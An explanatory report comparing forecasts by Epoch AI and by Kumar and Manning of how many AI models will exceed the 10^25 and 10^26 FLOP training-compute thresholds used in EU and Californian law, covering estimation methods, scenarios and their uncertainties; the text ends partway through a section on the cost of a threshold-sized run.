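# Forecasts of how many AI models and developers will exceed training compute thresholds

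## What compute thresholds are and what the forecasts count

A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which a rule applies to an AI model or its developer. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication, used to train the model. The two most important legal thresholds are 10^25 FLOP, in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26 FLOP, in a California statute and in a US export-control rule that the government has since dropped. Both thresholds are fixed, while the compute used to train frontier models has grown roughly four- to fivefold a year over the past decade, so more models exceed each threshold over time.

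Two forecasts published in spring 2025 estimate how many AI models will exceed training compute thresholds. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps databases of AI models, runs to 2030 and gives a median of over 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by then. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) runs to the end of 2028 and forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by then. Both forecasts rest on the same Epoch AI dataset and so use its definition of a model, which differs in several ways from the definitions in law.

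### Why regulators count arithmetic

The amount of arithmetic needed to train a language model depends mainly on two quantities: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Hence the usual approximation:

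training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

It holds for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one of these. It has 405 billion parameters, and with about 15.6 trillion training tokens the sum is

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

which is nearly four times the European threshold and a little over a third of the Californian one.

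Compute thresholds appeal to regulators partly for practical reasons. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that training compute combines model size and data size into one figure, which is fairly easy for providers to calculate. Providers can also calculate it before the main training run begins, because they have to reserve the hardware by then. A test of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, requires a model that is at least partly trained and agreement on what the test should be.

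The other reason is that compute loosely tracks capability. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). But better training methods produce more capable models from the same compute, and the Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". Recital 111 of the AI Act, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes it as one of several relevant approximations. So compute works best as a first filter, an easy way to pick out models to examine more closely.

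### The rules at 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The AI Act uses its threshold this way. Under Article 51, a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and is therefore classified as a model with systemic risk. The presumption remains in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as consolidated to 27 July 2026. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met the threshold or will meet it. The provider must also evaluate the model, mitigate its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

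According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as subject to these duties. It has been able to enforce the rules with fines since 2 August 2026, but providers of models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

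California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, sets its threshold ten times higher. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the enacted law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications by the developer. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning would therefore have a frontier model. Any developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report when it deploys the model, but only those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks.

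The Biden administration issued the US AI Diffusion Framework in January 2025. It used 10^26 FLOP to define "controlled models", which faced a number of requirements, but it never took practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the framework and told officials not to enforce it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). Commerce explained that the framework would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until new rulemaking was complete, according to GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. The formal repeal came only in late 2026, according to an investment newsletter (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). The repeal seems to be part of the interim rule of 19 November 2026,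 which restores earlier licence requirements for advanced chips (Morrison Foerster, a law firm, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on which compute counts toward the legal total. Providers in the EU must generally count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private samples of synthetic training data and keeps the best 10, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. It may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model from which a smaller one learns by distillation (imitating the larger model's outputs). A small model can therefore gain much of a large one's ability and stay well under 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 per cent, so a model reported in good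 faith at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could actually have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

### What counts as one model

The forecasts count publicly known, notable models that each have their own training run. Epoch AI considers a model notable if it meets any of five conditions: over 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million in 2023 dollars, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, or clear historical importance. Almost any model near the frontier meets the cost condition.

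"A training run of its own" excludes post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot or a reasoning system. GPT-4o counts once, and DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count together as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. The rule means Epoch AI doesn't have to track a large number of poorly documented variants, but it also means that some important variants, such as R1, are not counted separately.

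The European Commission also treats a large pre-training run and everything the same provider later does to the model as one model, so V3 and R1 would count once. But if another company modifies a model using more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model, with duties of its own. For Llama 3.1 405B the cutoff would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to pass the systemic-risk threshold by itself. If the original model carries systemic risk and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The forecasts do not count such modifications. In July 2025 the Commission thought that few would reach the cutoff, but expected the number to grow.

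The counts also differ from what the laws cover because a database can include only models that have been announced. Rahman, Owen and You (2024), in *Tracking large-scale AI models*, searched benchmark leaderboards, model repositories and news in 15 languages besides English, but still warned that laboratories may build large models and keep them secret. The laws can cover such models. In California, a company can qualify as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model above the threshold, even if it has not released the model. In the EU, using a model internally can count as placing it on the market if that use is essential to a service for others. The forecasts miss these models if they are unannounced, but include some that neither the EU nor the US would regulate, such as those that a Chinese company trains and offers only in China.

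In April 2025, Kumar and Manning also questioned whether image and video generators count as general-purpose AI. The Commission's guidelines mostly settled this three months later. Under the guidelines, a model that turns text into images or video and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train will normally count as general-purpose unless it can do only a narrow set of tasks.

Counts of notable models also miss a larger share of models at lower compute thresholds. When Epoch AI made its forecast, it knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 of them were notable, and only 84 of those had a specific compute estimate. The gap was small at 10^25 FLOP in 2025 because models of that size were still close to the frontier. As the frontier moves up, more of the models just above 10^25 FLOP will be ordinary products that nobody cites or documents, and a count of notable models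 will fall further short of the real total.

Most of the headline forecasts are cumulative, meaning they count every model above a threshold released up to a given date. A yearly count covers only one year's releases. If developers release the first 10 models above a threshold one year and 10 more the next, the yearly count stays at 10 while the cumulative count doubles to 20. A cumulative count cannot fall, even when companies withdraw old models.

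Counting models is also different from counting developers. The AI Act and SB 53 both place duties on companies, and a company can do some of the work once for all its models. For example, a provider can write a single copyright policy that covers all of them. A regulator overseeing twenty models therefore has a different job if they come from four companies than if they come from twenty.

### Estimating compute that developers do not disclose

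Few developers publish their training compute, so most of the figures in the database are estimates, of uneven quality. The best ones use the formula above, with a published parameter count and dataset size. Failing that, an estimate can start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed of a chip × share of that speed achieved

The Commission's guidelines give the example of an image generator that took 200,000 hours of chip time to train. At a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations a second and 50 per cent utilisation, that is about 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 from its training hardware and the length of the run. For Mistral Large, it estimated chip time by dividing the known training cost by what a cloud company charged for chips. Estimates based on cost can be imprecise. Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens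 of millions of dollars to train, which gives a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a factor of nine.

When a developer discloses none of this, Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute it knows. It then reads off the compute that corresponds to the model's score on each curve and takes the median across all available benchmarks. Because newer models get higher scores from the same compute, it fits the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It does not use the method for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, whose scores also depend on how much compute they use while answering.

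To test the method, Epoch AI held back some models with known training compute and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Errors of this size are tolerable for tracking a trend over several orders of magnitude, but much less so for deciding whether a model exceeds a threshold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the European threshold, but the benchmark estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 put it over.

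Video generators lack standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which Meta reported at slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Epoch judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 probably exceeded 10^25 FLOP, because viewers preferred their output to Movie Gen's and both companies had more hardware.

### The models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025

Epoch AI used these methods to identify 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP by the middle of 2025. The models come from 12 developers.

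| Developer | Models | Number |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o1, o3, Sora | 8 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Veo 2, Veo 3 | 6 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 | 5 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Behemoth | 2 |
| xAI | Grok-2, Grok-3 | 2 |
| Inflection | Inflection-2, Inflection-2.5 | 2 |
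| Mistral | Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2 | 2 |
| Zhipu | GLM-4 (0116), GLM-4-Plus | 2 |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron-4 340B | 1 |
| ByteDance | Doubao-pro | 1 |
| Huawei | Pangu Ultra | 1 |
| Aramco | Metabrain | 1 |

Three companies account for 19 of the 33 models. Only Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, had central estimates above 10^26. The forecasts start from similar counts. Kumar and Manning, writing in April 2025, put them at about 30 models above 10^25 FLOP and 2 above 10^26. The list ends in mid-2025, so it doesn't show how many such models exist now.

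The total is uncertain even for its own date. Epoch AI rates 9 of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and 10 as speculative, and gives no figure for 8 of the speculative ones. Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training. Inflection-2 is estimated at exactly 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough for a list of models with "at least" that much compute but not for a law that requires more. Inflection-2.5 comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on the company's statement that it used 40 per cent of GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI included it because it outperforms Inflection-2. The list also has separate entries for o1 and o3, although Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built both on an existing frontier model. Both might well be merged into other entries under the rule that merges DeepSeek-V3 with R1.

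Those doubts are mostly reasons to think the true count is lower. It could also be higher, because Epoch AI believed that 22 further models, including the video generators Kling and Seedance, were under 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule them out. If all 22 were over the threshold, the mid-2025 count would be 55.

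## Epoch AI's projection to 2030

Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's database with an estimate above 10^26 FLOP, came out in February 2025. Three months later Epoch projected about 10 such models by the start of 2026 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures come from a simulation with four steps:

1. Estimate the compute of each year's largest training run from the money spent on the cluster, the computing power a dollar buys and the length of the run.
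2. Spread the year's other models below the largest one, following the pattern of past years.
3. Draw as many models from that spread as developers are likely to release in the year.
4. Count the models above the threshold and add them to the total from earlier years.

The simulation has six inputs. The first step uses spending, price-performance and run length. The second uses the historical spread of compute and the number of models near the largest run, and the third uses the total number of notable models per year. Epoch built its scenarios by varying spending and the two model counts. The other three inputs stay the same in every scenario, and their uncertainty sets the width of the confidence intervals.

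### The largest training run

The starting point is a cluster that cost about $3 billion at the beginning of 2025, counting chips, servers, switches and cables. An H100, then NVIDIA's standard training chip, cost $24,000 to $48,000 with its share of the other equipment. At the midpoint of $36,000, the budget buys

$3 billion ÷ $36,000 ≈ 83,000 chips

Each chip can perform up to 990 × 10^12 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and training runs achieve 20 to 60 per cent of the peak. At 40 per cent, over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), the cluster performs

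83,000 × (990 × 10^12) × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP

That is well below the estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, but the calculation is conservative. It uses a speed of 990 × 10^12, the bottom of Epoch's range, which goes up to 1,979 × 10^12 for less precise 8-bit arithmetic. The simulation also dates the H100 to July 2023 and assumes that price-performance improves from then on, so by the start of 2025 a dollar buys nearly 50% more computing. This brings the run to about 4.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

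From there all three inputs grow. In the median scenario chips get about 1.4 times faster each year but also somewhat dearer, so the computing power per dollar grows 1.3-fold. Runs get 13 per cent longer each year, which takes them from 100 days to about six months by 2030. Spending on the largest cluster roughly triples. Multiplied together, these give

3 × 1.3 × 1.13 ≈ 4.4

which is close to the 4.6-fold yearly growth in compute that Epoch assumes. The match isn't independent evidence, though. Epoch started from the growth in compute and divided out the other two factors to get the growth in spending.

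The growth in compute itself is fairly well supported. In an earlier analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI found that the compute of frontier models had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.6 to 4.9. It also tried predicting the compute of later models from that of GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Growth of 4x a year gives 10^25 FLOP by the release of GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 by that of Gemini Ultra, while the two models are estimated to have used 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. A forecaster in 2020 would have been much less certain, because the data available then supported anything from about 3x to 7x. More recent figures are similar, at 4.4x a year for models since 2010 and, on a page updated in November 2026, 5x a year for frontier language models since 2020. The choice among these rates makes little difference over five years, since growth of 4.6x a year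 leads to a largest run only 1.6 times bigger than growth of 4.2x.

The spending figures are harder to reconcile. Tripling $3 billion every year would give $729 billion after five years, but the median scenario has a $200 billion cluster in 2030, which implies growth of about 2.3x a year. That rate is closer to what researchers have measured directly. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by the electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI, cites the cost of training frontier models growing 2.4x a year. In a dataset of over 500 AI supercomputers, Epoch AI found that hardware costs doubled every year.

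With a $200 billion cluster and the other two growth rates unchanged, the largest run in 2030 would use about 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP. Steady growth of 4.6x a year would give 5.8 × 10^29. Both are more than a thousand times California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so the difference should hardly affect the count of models above it, though it matters more for thresholds closer to the frontier.

Run length could cause a larger error. Epoch AI attributes past growth in compute to training time, which grew 1.53-fold a year, the number of chips (1.69-fold) and the speed of each chip (1.41-fold). Longer runs thus accounted for about a third of the growth. Runs can't keep getting longer indefinitely, because a developer that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months, and expects frontier language models to reach that limit around May 2027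 if current trends hold, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The 13 per cent growth in the median scenario already allows for a slowdown, and EPRI similarly expects 10 to 20 per cent. But if run length grows more slowly and compute keeps growing at the same rate, companies have to enlarge their clusters faster than before, though EPRI points out that they might accept slower growth in compute instead. The largest run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, whereas the worked example above would pass 1.2 × 10^27 by the start of 2026.

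### The models below it

To place the rest of each year's models, Epoch AI fitted a trend line to the training compute of notable models from 2010 to 2024 and measured how far each model lay above or below it. It then rescaled the results so that the largest run equals 1. The distribution has a long tail, with a few models near the top and many that used far less compute.

Epoch then adjusts the spread of compute across models so that a chosen number of them use more than 10 per cent as much compute as the largest run. In the median scenario, this number grows 11 per cent a year and reaches 11 in 2030. The adjustment changes how much compute individual models use, but not the size of the largest run or the total number of models.

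The number of models above a fixed threshold climbs so fast because the threshold becomes a smaller fraction of the largest training run. When the largest run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, another model needs a fifth of that compute to pass 10^26 FLOP, and few models use that much. Once the largest run reaches 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a five-hundredth is enough, so quite ordinary notable models pass.

The total number of models is the weakest of the main inputs. The median scenario extends the 18 per cent annual growth since 2010 in notable models whose compute Epoch can estimate, and reaches 162 models in 2030. (The same extrapolation gives 140 elsewhere in the report.) But the number of these models has fallen slightly since 2021. Epoch thinks the fall is mostly a delay in the data, since a paper may take years to collect the 1,000 citations that can qualify its model as notable. In a copy of the database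 from a year earlier, the decline starts in an earlier year, which supports this explanation. But Epoch also says part of the fall could be real, and developers' growing secrecy would reduce the number of models with compute estimates even if they released as many models as before.

Whether linear or exponential growth fits the historical data better depends on the start year. A straight line that adds three or four models a year fits slightly better for 2010 to 2024, but an exponential fits better if the data start in 2000. Epoch used the exponential for its median and the straight line for its conservative scenario.

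### Three scenarios

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Cumulative models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building, such as one of 400,000 NVIDIA chips, due in mid-2026, that Epoch estimated would cost about $17 billion. But AI progress disappoints, spending levels off, and only one or two developers keep spending at this level. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect trillions of dollars in revenue from automation within a decade, and many developers stay close to the frontier.

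Epoch calls these two scenarios plausible extremes and gives neither a probability. It concedes that low spending and high concentration need not go together, but combined them to get the lowest counts. For the aggressive scenario, Epoch set the share of models near the frontier at 18 per cent, mainly to match an earlier forecast by its own staff, whose 90th-percentile estimates averaged 25 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026. In March 2025 it also asked 13 staff members to forecast spending and the number of models near the frontier, and the scenarios roughly follow their average. The scenarios are therefore consistent with the views of people who know the data well, but this agreement doesn't show whether those views are accurate.

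On the median path, there are about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by 2027, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The total roughly triples during 2026, but grows by about 70 per cent a year from 2028 to 2030. Growth has to slow eventually, because the number of new models above the threshold can't exceed the number of new notable models. If the number of notable models per year grows by 18 per cent annually to reach 162 in 2030, there will be about 500 in total from 2025 to 2029, and the projected 235 is nearly half of that.

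The scenarios already differ widely by 2027, when the conservative one has about 10 models above 10^26 FLOP and the aggressive one about 80. For comparison, Kumar and Manning forecast 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold mostly delays the growth. In the median scenario, models above 10^27 FLOP appear about a year later than those above 10^26 and still number over 100 by 2030. The first models above 10^28 FLOP appear in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the scenario.

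Epoch AI also gives an 80 per cent confidence interval for each scenario. These intervals reflect uncertainty in only the three inputs that stay the same across scenarios, so the interval around the median leaves out uncertainty about spending and the number of models. The range from 61 to 528 is a better guide to the forecast's uncertainty.

### Which inputs matter most

To find out which inputs most affect the results, Epoch moved one input at a time from its lowest to its highest value and recorded the change in the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. At first the number of models near the frontier matters most, because a model above 10^26 FLOP in 2025 is by definition close to the largest run. The count therefore depends on how many companies can keep up with the leader.

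The choice of frontier scenario matters relatively little by 2030, because all three scenarios put the frontier well past 10^26 FLOP after 2028, and most models above the threshold are then far behind the leader. The total number of notable models matters more over time, because by 2030 10^26 FLOP is about average for a notable model. The spread of compute across models matters throughout. Its shape has varied a lot from year to year, and swapping the 2010 spread for the 2017 one, or the reverse, can change the counts by up to a factor of two.

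Spending has a smaller effect, and price-performance and run length hardly matter. Epoch says this is because its uncertainty about price-performance and run length spans a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for spending in 2030. But its spending scenarios range from $30 billion to $1 trillion, a factor of about 33, so the gap in uncertainty may be smaller than Epoch implies.

The results for 2030 therefore depend less on the size of the largest clusters than on how many notable models with known compute appear each year. If developers publish less, or if Epoch finds fewer of the smaller models, the count will be lower than projected even if companies train as many models as Epoch expected.

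### The power check

The scenarios set the cost of only the largest cluster, so Epoch checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all the models together. It added up the projected compute for each year, calculated how many of the best chips could perform it in twelve months, and estimated the power those chips would need. In the median scenario, all models together use about five times as much compute as the largest one.

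The first versions of the median and aggressive scenarios failed this check. Epoch therefore lowered the cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion in the median scenario and from about $2 trillion to $1 trillion in the aggressive one. With these changes, training in 2030 needs about 50 gigawatts in the median scenario, roughly the summer generating capacity of Pennsylvania, and 700 gigawatts in the aggressive one. The research firm SemiAnalysis had estimated 11 gigawatts for all AI data centres worldwide in 2024.

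Epoch expected total AI capacity to reach around 100 gigawatts by 2030, so the median scenario would use half of it for training, which is possible but fairly demanding. In its summary of the later work with EPRI, Epoch AI still considers more than 100 gigawatts plausible, but says that AI companies currently divide their power about equally between training, experiments and running models for users. If training kept a one-third share, 50 gigawatts for training would require 150 gigawatts in total. The check also assumes that every chip works all year. If some stood idle between runs, developers would need more chips and more power capacity.

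The aggressive scenario is much harder to defend. It would need 700 gigawatts, which is about the highest estimate of total power demand in a report by the research organisation RAND, so training would have to take almost all of that power. The hardware for all the models would cost up to $13 trillion, nearly half the yearly output of the US economy. Epoch AI calls this plausible but unlikely.

A later Epoch AI article on construction times gives another reason for doubt. OpenAI's stock of computing hardware was growing about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But bigger projects take longer, because companies have to build data centres, then power plants and eventually chip factories. The article estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, which would delay the trillion-dollar cluster to around 2035. The argument applies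 to a company's whole stock of hardware, so training runs could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two if they took a larger share of it. Even so, a trillion-dollar cluster for one training run in 2030 looks very ambitious.

### The backtest

Epoch AI also tested its method on past data. Using only data up to 2022, it predicted how many models would pass each of the four highest compute thresholds in 2024, and was off by 5 models on average. Using data up to 2019, before GPT-3, it was off by 8.5. Epoch takes this as some assurance that its projections to 2030 are roughly right.

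The test is encouraging but limited. Epoch extrapolated the average trend in training compute directly, whereas the full simulation builds it from hardware spending and the distribution of compute. The errors are therefore little evidence of how well Epoch can predict spending or the number of companies near the frontier. Both tests also had 2024 as their target year, so an unusual year would have affected both.

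The errors are in yearly counts, while the headline forecasts are cumulative. If the forecast were 8.5 models too high every year for five years, it would overstate the total by about 42, or 18 per cent of the projected 235. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out. But the projected counts for the late 2020s are much higher than those for 2024, and the errors may well grow with them.

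### What the model leaves out

The projection is based on a database that undercounts models far below the frontier. In 2025, the database omitted about three in four of the known models above 10^23 FLOP. By the end of the decade, 10^26 FLOP will be about as far below the largest training run as 10^23 was in 2025. The median scenario has nearly 80 new models a year passing 10^26 in 2028 and 2029. If the database again included only one in four, the real number would be over 300 a year. The figure of 235 is therefore probably too low, in that scenario, as a forecast of all the models a regulator might have to deal with.

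Epoch also left algorithmic progress out of its inputs, because nobody knows how it affects investment. It cites estimates that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. If AI stops improving beyond some amount of compute, spending will slow because better methods will get developers to that point sooner. Otherwise, better methods make each new model more valuable and could increase spending. Recent history fits the second case better. EPRI notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched comparable US models with around 10 per cent of the compute, and that after it released R1 in January 2025, every large US cloud company announced substantial increases in its AI investment for the year.

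Algorithmic progress will also make models trained with a given amount of compute more capable. If methods improve at the rates Epoch cites, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2030 will be as capable as one trained with between 2 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP using 2025 methods. The 235 models would then include many that are far behind the 2030 frontier but well ahead of Grok-3.

Epoch treats the inputs as independent, although high spending could speed up chip development or shorten training runs. It assumes that companies will keep investing in training as usual, and leaves open whether using more compute to answer questions would change that. It also ignores regulation. A legal threshold gives developers a reason to stop just below it, or to distil a smaller model from a larger one, and both would reduce the number of models above the threshold. The projection does not cover the number of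 developers, which Epoch names as a priority for future work.

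## The projection to 2028 and the number of developers

Epoch AI starts with the largest training run and places other models below it, while Kumar and Manning start with all the compute the world uses for AI, take the part that goes into training released models, and divide it among models of different sizes. This calculation produces the number of models, so they don't have to extrapolate it from past counts. That extrapolation was the weakest of Epoch's main inputs.

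### From total compute to a number of models

Kumar and Manning weight two estimates of how fast total AI compute is growing, 3.4x and 6.3x a year, and get a median of 4.1x. They assign 40 per cent of the total, and 30 per cent in later years, to training models that developers release. They then divide this training compute by model size, using the curve

A(m) = m^k

Here m is a model's size (in training compute) relative to the year's largest model, and A(m) is the share of training compute that goes into models of size m or smaller. If k = 1, models up to a tenth of the largest one's size use 10 per cent of the compute, and larger models use the other 90 per cent. In the forecast, k is between 0.9 and 1.1.

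To turn shares of compute into numbers of models, one also needs the largest model share, s, which is the fraction of the year's training compute that went into the largest model. A typical model within one order of magnitude of the largest is about 0.316 times its size, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and so takes 0.316s of the total. With k = 1, the number of models in this range is therefore about

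0.9 ÷ (0.316 × s)

If s = 0.5, there are about 6 such models, and if s = 0.05, there are 57. The formula is rough for large s. When one model uses half of the compute, only 40 per cent is left for the others in the range, which is enough for two or three of typical size.

A smaller s also reduces the largest model's training compute, because the total is fixed, but this effect is weaker. If a year's training compute is 1,000 times a threshold, lowering s from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the number of models above the threshold from about 15 to about 97.

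The next order of magnitude down gets 9 per cent of the compute, but each of its models uses about a tenth as much, so it contains the same number of models, as does every order of magnitude below it. With k = 0.9, each order of magnitude contains 26 per cent more models than the one above it, and with k = 1.1 it contains 21 per cent fewer. The number of models that pass a fixed threshold in a year is thus roughly the number per order of magnitude multiplied by the number of orders of magnitude between the threshold and the largest run.

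For example, s = 0.2 gives 14 models per order of magnitude. The largest run grows 4.1x a year, or 0.61 orders of magnitude, so each year has about 9 more new models above the threshold than the year before. Starting from Grok-3's 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025, this gives about 9, 18, 27 and 36 new models above 10^26 FLOP in the four years from 2025 to 2028, for a total of about 90.

### Results for the two legal thresholds

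The full simulation, which draws the uncertain inputs from ranges, gives similar numbers for the end of 2028:

| Threshold | Median cumulative count | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 81 | 45–148 |

About half of the models above the European threshold would therefore also exceed the Californian one. The median count above 10^26 FLOP rises from 24 at the end of 2026 to 47 a year later, an increase of about 23 models, and about 34 more are added in 2028. The count above 10^25 FLOP would have to grow by an average of 37 models a year to rise from roughly 30 in April 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028.

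The choice of growth estimate has a fairly small effect on the projected number of models. The rough formula with s = 0.2 gives about 12 fewer models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 if compute grows 3.4x a year from 2025 to 2028 instead of 4.1x, and about 27 more if it grows 6.3x. Over four years, growth of 6.3x instead of 3.4x makes the largest run more than ten times larger, but each tenfold increase in the largest run adds only 14 models a year.

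According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, less than either of Kumar and Manning's estimates. If it kept tripling each year through 2028, the formula would give about 19 fewer models above 10^25 FLOP than with 4.1x growth. But OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, so the largest training runs could grow faster than the world's stock if the leading companies keep increasing their share.

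Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the model counts of 2020 to 2023, but they had drawn its parameters from those same years. A good fit shows that the curve describes those years reasonably well, but it is weak evidence that the method works for other years. Epoch's backtest is stronger evidence because it at least predicted 2024 from earlier data.

### Why Epoch AI expects more models

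Epoch gives its counts for the start of each year, which can be matched with Kumar and Manning's for the end of the year before. The cumulative medians above 10^26 FLOP are:

| Date | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 24 | about 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 | about 80 |

The first pair is close, but by the end of 2027 Epoch's figure is 70 per cent higher. This is partly because the largest training run grows 4.6x a year in Epoch AI's forecast, while in Kumar and Manning's, total compute grows 4.1x a year and a falling share of it goes to training. Starting from Grok-3 in 2025, Epoch's rate gives a largest run of about 10^28 FLOP in 2027, and Kumar and Manning's gives 8 × 10^27, or 6 × 10^27 if the training share has already dropped from 40 to 30 per cent. But even the larger gap is only about 0.2 orders of magnitude, or 3 models a year at 14 models per order of magnitude.

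Most of the gap comes from how models below the frontier are distributed in each forecast. Epoch's growth rates imply about 8 models within one order of magnitude of the largest training run in 2027, fewer than the 14 in the example above. They also imply nearly 100 notable models that year, and Epoch expects about 50 of them to exceed 10^26 FLOP. More than 40 of those 50 must therefore use at most a tenth of the largest run's compute. Kumar and Manning's curve has roughly equal numbers of models in each order of magnitude, so it has far fewer at that distance from the frontier.

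The forecasts diverge over time because the count depends more on these smaller models as 10^26 FLOP falls further behind the frontier. If Epoch's count grows steadily between its figures for the start of 2028 and 2030, it reaches about 137 at the end of 2028, near the top of Kumar and Manning's 90 per cent interval.

### From models to developers

Like Epoch, Kumar and Manning don't forecast the number of developers. Their closest measure is the largest model share, s. This share is low when many companies train models of similar size, because no model accounts for much of the total, and high when one company pulls far ahead. One would therefore expect a low s with more firms at the frontier.

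The projection counts models, and one company can train several large ones in a year. The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, an average of 2.75 each. At that ratio, 165 models would mean 60 developers. But the same 12 companies could reach 165 on their own if each added about three models a year. OpenAI had already kept that pace, with seven models in about 27 months after releasing GPT-4.

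The number of models can also grow much faster than the number of developers. According to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*, the number of developers of language models for cognitive tasks rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, while the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. The average rose from about 2.4 models per developer to nearly 10, so the ratio is far from constant. These figures can't be used to convert between forecasts of models and forecasts of developers, because they include models of any size and probably variants that Epoch would merge.

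### The cost of passing a fixed threshold

The cost of a run of fixed size gives some idea of how many companies could pass a threshold if they wanted to. An H100 at 40 per cent utilisation performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^25 FLOP takes

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 7 million chip-hours

That is about 2,900 chips running for 100 days.

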